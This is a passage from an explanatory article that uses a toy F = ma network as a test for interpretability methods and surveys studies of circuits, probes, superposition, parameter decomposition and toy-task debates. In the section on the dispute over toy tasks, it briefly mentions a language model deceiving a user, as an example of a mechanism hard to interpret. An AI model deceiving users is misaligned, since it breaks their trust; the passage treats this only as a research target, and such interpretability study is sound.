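If the law's slopes for three values of α are −1, 0 and 1 and the network's are −0.9, 0 and 0.9, the score is 1 − 0.02/2 = 0.99. The actual network scored 0.988.

The score measures whether the frequency is proportional to the speed, but it can't detect a wrong constant. A network that computed 3v/λ would also get a perfect score, because each slope is measured relative to the network's own original output. Proportionality would be a weak test for F = ma too. A network that multiplies the acceleration by the average mass would pass, since doubling the acceleration doubles its output. To detect the product, a researcher also has to change the mass. The Doppler law doesn't need a second change because the wavelength is constant, so f is a linear function of v.

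To find a circuit, Chen and colleagues divided the network into 18 components. For each changed motion, they copied some components' activations from the run on that motion into the run on the original motion. Starting with no components, they repeatedly added the one that helped most. Three components recovered half of the consistency score, and nine recovered 91%. Copying the other nine instead lowered the score by 3.5, to about −2.5, which is possible because the score has no lower limit. As a control, they copied the first nine components' activations from unrelated moments in the recording, and the score fell by 3.05 instead of 0.09. Adding components one at a time can't rule out another nine-component circuit that works as well.

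Seven of the nine components belong to the part of the network that compares different times. A linear probe reading the speed from any single attention head (a unit that combines information from different places in the input) reached an R² of at most 0.21, but from the circuit's heads together it reached 0.76. The score fell by 0.35 when Chen and colleagues copied only the heads' attention patterns, which determine how strongly each moment draws on the others, and by 1.31 when they copied only the information that passes between the moments. They suggest that the network adjusts which moments it compares, using short gaps for fast motion and longer ones for slow motion.

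The radar can resolve speeds only up to 2.6 m/s. The fastest motion in the training data, averaged over the body, was 2.24 m/s, so Chen and colleagues limited α to between −1.16 and 1.16 in their main test. Within that range, the network followed the law closely, although the circuit departed from the law earlier for negative values. They suspect that other components handle the change of sign.

Beyond this range, up to α = ±2, both the network and the circuit stopped following the Doppler law, which still holds at these speeds. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the network failed because the radar doesn't resolve such speeds, because the training data didn't contain them, or both. With F = ma, the researcher generates the data, so they can separate the two causes by extending the training range.

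The Doppler law also predicts that sideways motion hardly affects the frequency, because to a first approximation it doesn't change the distance to the radar. When Chen and colleagues removed the motion towards and away from the radar and scaled the sideways motion, they found only small responses.

Measured data bring the test closer to how people use such networks, but they make the ground truth less exact. The surface-area weights only estimate how strongly each body part reflects radar waves. The average frequency also leaves out the finer structure of the spectrum, which other components may produce. Chen and colleagues tested only one linear law and one network design.

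### Whether two networks learn the same theory

All these studies compare a network with a description that the researchers chose. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) instead compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

Classical mechanics has two standard ways to derive motion from a single function. One uses the Hamiltonian, which is usually the kinetic energy plus the potential energy, and the other uses the Lagrangian, which is usually the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. Each has its own rule for calculating the acceleration. For a simple oscillator, the Hamiltonian is (v² + x²)/2, and the acceleration is the negative of its slope with respect to x, which is −x. The Lagrangian is (v² − x²)/2, and the acceleration here is its slope with respect to x, which is also −x.

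Fu and colleagues' networks could use either description or a different one. Each network learned a function S of position x and velocity v. A final layer predicted the acceleration as a weighted sum of 172 terms built from x, v and the derivatives of S. A network that learned several physical systems had a separate S for each but a single shared final layer.

On the oscillator, one network gave significant weight to 42 terms, although −x alone would be enough. Most of these terms were different ways of writing the same thing. If S is quadratic, its second derivatives are constants, so multiplying x by any of them just gives a multiple of x. A researcher who counted terms would therefore overestimate how complicated the network's theory was.

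Fu and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of four systems and compared them. They reduced each network's 172 contributions to the single combination that varied most and found that these combinations were strongly correlated across networks. They conclude that the networks learned the same theory. But they also report that, for these simple systems, this combination mostly matches the true acceleration. Accurate networks must agree on the acceleration, so the correlation may show little more than that the networks predict well.

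Training on more systems narrowed the range of theories a network could use. Fu and colleagues trained 1,000 networks, starting with the oscillator and adding a new system every 10,000 training steps: a pendulum, gravity, a relativistic oscillator and two invented systems. Some networks that had succeeded on the oscillator failed on a later system, and the number of significant terms fell as one final layer had to account for more systems. Méloux and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained networks on several logic gates at once. For F = ma, a researcher might train one network on several laws that share a multiplication step.

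Fu and colleagues classified the theories by fitting each S to a weighted sum of the kinetic and potential energies. They called a theory Hamiltonian if the two weights had the same sign and Lagrangian if the signs were opposite. On the oscillator or the pendulum, more than 90% of the networks were Hamiltonian. On harder systems, most became Lagrangian. They also tested how well the final layer's contributions could reproduce the terms of each description. For a double pendulum, the R² was 0.97 for the Lagrangian and 0.73 for the Hamiltonian. For the relativistic oscillator, the values were 0.9999 and 0.9995, too close to favour either.

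Fu and colleagues attribute the switch to the networks' inputs, which were positions and velocities. The Lagrangian uses these directly, but the Hamiltonian needs momentum, which is not always a simple multiple of velocity. The harder systems had no accurate Hamiltonian description in these coordinates, so the data format largely determined which theory the networks could learn.

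## What carries over to large language models

Methods that work on the F = ma network may fail on a large language model, even when the model is doing much the same task, such as multiplying 47 by 6. The language model reads and writes numbers as text, represents thousands of other features in the same activations, and was trained on data that interpretability researchers didn't choose. Researchers also don't know which intermediate quantities it computes.

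### Numbers written one digit at a time

The F = ma network receives the mass as one number, so a researcher can raise it from 2 to 2.1 and see how the force changes. A language model receives tokens, which are short pieces of text, and looks up a learned list of numbers for each one. Many recent models treat every digit as a separate token. No token lies between 2 and 3, so the output has no slope with respect to the mass. A researcher can still calculate slopes with respect to the lists, but the points between two lists don't correspond to any number. This is a problem for integrated gradients, which averages slopes at those points.

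A language model also writes its answer one digit at a time. In the interchange test for F = ma, the right intervention changes the output from 6 to 15. The model would write the 1 first and the 5 in a later step, so an intervention could change the second digit without changing the first.

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found directions that behave this way in Gemma4-12B-it, a 48-layer model that reads both text and images. They tested it on additions and subtractions with numbers up to 99, and used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions in layer 43 that control the answer. When they swapped the values along these directions between two problems, the model wrote the other problem's complete answer in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the operation and on whether the problem was text or an image.

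They then split these directions into nine that can directly affect the output layer's choice of the next digit and 13 that can't. The 13 still encoded the number, but the model seemed to barely use them. Swapping them alone produced the other problem's complete answer in only 3% to 6% of cases.

To test what the hidden directions do, Juan and colleagues combined values from two different problems. For example, they set the nine visible directions to the values for 52 and the 13 hidden ones to the values for 57. The model still started with a 5, but in 69% of such tests it completed the number to match the hidden directions (57), and in 4% to match the visible ones (52). The model had evidently stored the whole result before it started writing. A researcher who checked only the first digit would have concluded that the hidden directions were readable but unused, like the quotient in Darade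 and Thorat's networks.

### Which quantities to look for

For F = ma, a researcher can list the likely ways a network could multiply and work out how each would show up in the hidden layers. For a language model, toy tasks can suggest which methods to look for, but these suggestions may be wrong. Small networks trained on modular addition place numbers around circles, and Juan and colleagues saw similar circles in Gemma4, where answers are arranged by their last digit from about layer 35.

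To test whether the circles account for the intervention's effect, researchers kept only the 11 directions in each model that best matched them. These recovered 23% of the full effect in Gemma4 and 84% in Llama3.1-8B, another language model. The mechanism known from toy networks therefore seems to explain most of the effect in Llama3.1-8B but little of it in Gemma4.

Juan and colleagues also studied the multiplication of numbers up to 99 by a single digit. They searched for the intermediate values of the usual written method. For 47 × 6, the first step is 7 × 6 = 42, which gives a final digit of 2 and a carry of 4. The second step is 4 × 6 + 4 = 28, so the answer is 282.

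Probes could read the product's approximate size at an earlier layer than its exact value. At that earlier layer, a probe for the exact product did poorly, although the correct answer was often among its top guesses. The exact product became much easier to read around layer 35. Juan and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a rough estimate and refines it.

The early signal could come from the two factors alone. Over all 1,000 pairs, a weighted sum of the factors explains about 84% of the variance in their product, so a probe could find the product's approximate size in a layer that holds both factors but hasn't multiplied them. To rule this out, a researcher could compare the probe with one that receives only the factors, the baseline used for F = ma.

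The interventions had weaker effects than for addition and subtraction, spread over more layers. Changing the first intermediate value (42 in the example) had the most effect around layer 36, while changing the second (28) had a weaker effect over more of the later layers.

Juan and colleagues also paired products that have the same last two digits but different second intermediate values, such as 47 × 6 = 282 (28) and 97 × 6 = 582 (58). They could switch this value almost perfectly in some layers, but the model wrote the matching answer much less often. In an F = ma network, by contrast, replacing the mass that the network uses is enough to produce the new force.

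### Superposition

Each layer of Gemma4 has 3,840 activations per token, so it has room for 3,840 mutually perpendicular directions. A language model probably needs to represent many more features than that, because it has to handle grammar, facts and style as well as numbers. It can fit them in by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* recounts how researchers at the AI company Anthropic investigated this with toy models in 2022.

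The simplest example has three features in two dimensions, whose directions are 120° apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2. ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, so the network recovers all three features correctly. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, measuring along either of their directions gives only 1/2. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

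In the F = ma task, every input includes both mass and acceleration, and the network has 32 units per layer to represent them. Compressing them into fewer dimensions would have little benefit, so a method can pass the test without having to handle superposition. A researcher could make the test harder by training one network on many laws, with only a few relevant to each input, and giving it a layer with fewer units than there are quantities to represent.

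Superposition also makes interventions harder to interpret. In 3,840 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions typically overlap by about 1.6%. That is negligible for one pair, but if 200 features with random directions are active at equal strength, a measurement along another feature's direction will typically be off by about 23% of that strength. Changing the activations along one direction also slightly changes the readings of other features, so if the output changes, a researcher can't be sure which feature caused it.

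### Energy features in a language model

A researcher who trains an F = ma network can choose which pairs of mass and acceleration to leave out of the training data. With a language model, the researcher can choose the test questions but usually not the training data. The model may have memorized 7 × 8 = 56 because it appeared so often in training, but still have to calculate 97 × 6. Checking that both answers are correct doesn't show which one was memorized and which was calculated.

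Researchers can regain some control by putting the data in the prompt. In *Uncovering Emergent Physics Representations Learned In-Context by Large Language Models*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) simulated three masses joined by springs and three pendulums joined by springs. They gave the language model Qwen3 one series of past positions or velocities at a time, as a string of digits without instructions, and let it continue the series. Its forecasts generally became more accurate as the history grew from 64 to 1,024 time steps.

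Song and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of 17 layers into features. Some features correlated with the system's total, kinetic or potential energy much more strongly than with random values, especially in the middle layers. To test whether the model used these features, they took the four layers with the strongest correlations and zeroed the 1% of features that tracked energy best. Forecast errors rose for the springs at every history length tested, and for the pendulums mainly with longer histories.

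This is weaker evidence than a successful interchange. Removing any 1% of a layer's features might make the forecasts worse, as might replacing the activations with the autoencoder's imperfect copy. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features would control for both effects, but Song and colleagues don't describe such a comparison. They also didn't replace one energy value with another and check the new forecast against the laws of motion.

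The features may not represent total energy at all, because Song and colleagues shifted and rescaled each series before turning it into digits. Doubling every displacement and speed in a system of ideal springs quadruples the energy but leaves the rescaled digits unchanged. The model can't distinguish the two cases, so its features can track total energy only indirectly. For example, stiffer springs store more energy when stretched and also oscillate faster, and the model can detect that speed from the digits. The digits could contain more information about kinetic and potential energy, because these rise and fall during the motion.

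Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that Qwen3 uses energy to make its forecasts, as Liao and Cao's pendulum network illustrates.

### Parameter decomposition from toy models to a language model

Researchers developed parameter decomposition on toy models and then applied it to a language model. The method splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simple parts that add up to the original weights. Each part computes one weighted sum of the incoming activations and outputs the result along one direction.

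*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents a version from the interpretability company Goodfire. For each input, a second network estimates which parts the model needs. The method then adjusts the parts so that as few as possible are needed and removing the rest leaves the output unchanged.

The method requires that the unnecessary parts be removable in any combination. Suppose one part adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3, so the method has to count both as necessary. It also searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most, and trains the parts to make that change smaller.

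On toy models, researchers could compare the parts found by parameter decomposition with known mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the method can recover such mechanisms even when they are in superposition or spread across several units or layers.

Bushnaq and colleagues then applied the new version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. Nobody has a list of this model's true mechanisms, so they had to rely on indirect checks.

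They first tested how well the model predicts text when parts of it are weakened or removed. With the unnecessary parts weakened at random, the model did about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. With only the necessary parts, it did about as well as the original had after 12%.

The search for the most damaging removals gave worse results. The table shows how far the predictions moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities are identical.

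| What was removed | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary parts, after 20 search steps | 0.83 |
| Unnecessary parts, after 160 search steps | 25.3 |
| Unnecessary parts, after 320 search steps | 40.2 |
| All the decomposed weights | about 67 |

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is not robust at 160 steps or more, but argue that complete robustness might not be desirable. Still, some parts that the method labels unnecessary can matter a great deal in certain combinations.

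Other checks were more encouraging. When Bushnaq and colleagues made between half and four times as many parts available, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, which suggests that the method wasn't adding parts just because it had room for them. They also changed how the model predicts emoticons by editing a few parts by hand. These results suggest that the parts are useful, although other decompositions might pass the same checks.

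A toy model with 64 small circuits, only one of which is active at a time, also helps explain one of the method's weaknesses. A decomposition can merge the circuits in groups of eight, with one part for each group, and still meet the requirement to use as few parts as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in some decompositions, where one part seemed to be involved in two unrelated computations. They added a penalty for parts that the network needs too often, to make the method more likely to separate such computations.

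### Tiny networks that resist explanation

*AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, so the F = ma network, with 1,185, would be among the larger ones. One group of networks is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

ARC requires an explanation to let a researcher estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC compares this estimate with one made by running the network on random examples, using the same amount of computing. For a full understanding, ARC also requires that the explanation not depend on too many separate facts about the weights.

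The smallest network that ARC discusses in detail has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. Its output consists of six flat pieces. In four of them, the signs and sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network has to give both numbers equal weight, and it does so to within about one part in 2,000. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. Estimating the error rate by running the network would take tens of thousands of examples.

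ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but it could not fully explain one with 432, which finds the second-largest of 10 numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Some of its 16 hidden units keep track of the largest number so far, or of the largest with one number left out. ARC used this idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand. But most of the 11 remaining units in the trained network have too many strong connections to separate in this way, and ARC couldn't turn its partial explanation into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

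A researcher might identify how an F = ma network multiplies and still not meet this standard. For the ReLU design with evenly spaced thresholds, the maximum error of h²/16 follows from the weights, but only because someone chose those weights. In a trained network, the thresholds are uneven and the errors are harder to derive.

ARC argues that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand language models fully should first be able to explain these small networks. This argument doesn't rule out more limited goals. Juan and colleagues, for example, could redirect a language model's answers without explaining most of its 48 layers.

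### The dispute over toy tasks

AI safety researcher Stephen Casper and others doubt that success on toy tasks leads to useful methods. People can easily guess how a network might solve a toy task, but they mostly use neural networks for problems they don't know how to solve with an ordinary program. A researcher who knows the quarter-square formula can look for sums and differences in an F = ma network, but has no comparable formula for how a model writes an essay or deceives a user. Work that depends on a person guessing the mechanism may therefore not scale, and researchers may choose tasks on which their methods happen to work. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* similarly recommends analysing problems that matter, not only toy problems that illustrate a method.

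Defenders of toy tasks compare them with the peas that Gregor Mendel used to study heredity. He could count and cross their traits, and what he learned applied to many other species. *Which Circuit is it?*, a series of toy-model experiments, points out that researchers can sometimes list every possible subcircuit of a small network. They can then test which principles also hold in larger models. Superposition supports this argument, because researchers studied it in toy models and now design methods for language models to deal with it.

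The two sides disagree partly because they have different uses in mind. A known answer makes it easier to guess a mechanism, so success on a toy task is poor evidence that a method can discover an unknown one. But researchers also need known answers to catch methods that produce false explanations, and a very simple task can provide those answers. F = ma is better suited to this second use.

In 2023, Casper set a harder challenge than recovering a familiar equation. He trained a small transformer to label pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112 according to a secret rule, and asked others to work out the rule from the network. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn concluded that the network had no coherent algorithm and labelled each pair by interpolating from nearby ones. Casper accepted this as a qualified solution because they had not recovered the rule.

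*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* later gave a different explanation. With the pairs laid out in a grid, the network seemed to recognise the pattern of labels in each row and then roughly locate where the labels change. Adding the effects of four of its 1,024 hidden units reproduced 98.7% of its answers. The post also describes a similar transformer, built by hand, that followed the rule exactly, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove the trained network worked the same way.

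Casper found the second explanation compelling too, and there was no agreed test to decide between them. The two may be compatible, since a network could recognise row patterns and interpolate to find the boundaries. The rule was public by then, but knowing it was not enough to work out how the network applied it, just as knowing F = ma is not enough to work out how a network multiplies.

### How much weight to give a failure

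If a method gives a false result on an F = ma network, researchers have reason to distrust similar results on a language model, where the mistake would be harder to notice. In one case where a failure carried over, Emneby and colleagues found that directions from ordinary least squares failed the intervention test in both a small transformer and Llama-2-7B.

Success on a toy task means only that the method is worth trying on a larger model. Even an explanation that largely holds in one language model may account for much less in another, as the circles from modular addition did in Gemma4.

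Even a method's failure can be misleading if the toy task breaks an assumption that would be reasonable for a language model. To tell a network's mechanisms apart, parameter decomposition relies on an assumption by Bushnaq and colleagues that the network doesn't use them all equally on every input. A network that multiplies with two squaring units needs both for almost every pair of mass and acceleration. The method might leave the units as one part or divide them arbitrarily, but this would be weak evidence about how it would work on a language model that uses about 2% of its parts per token. Sparse autoencoders could have a similar problem, because mass and acceleration are always present.

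The activation function can also cause a failure that doesn't carry over. Second derivatives miss the interaction in a ReLU network, but they could detect interactions in the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, because its activation function, GELU, is smooth.

To check whether a failure comes from the task, a researcher can change the task to fit the method's assumptions. For parameter decomposition, this could mean training one network on several laws, such as F = ma and F = m + a, with an extra input that indicates which one applies. If the method still can't separate the calculations, the researcher can no longer attribute the failure to the F = ma task using every mechanism on every input.
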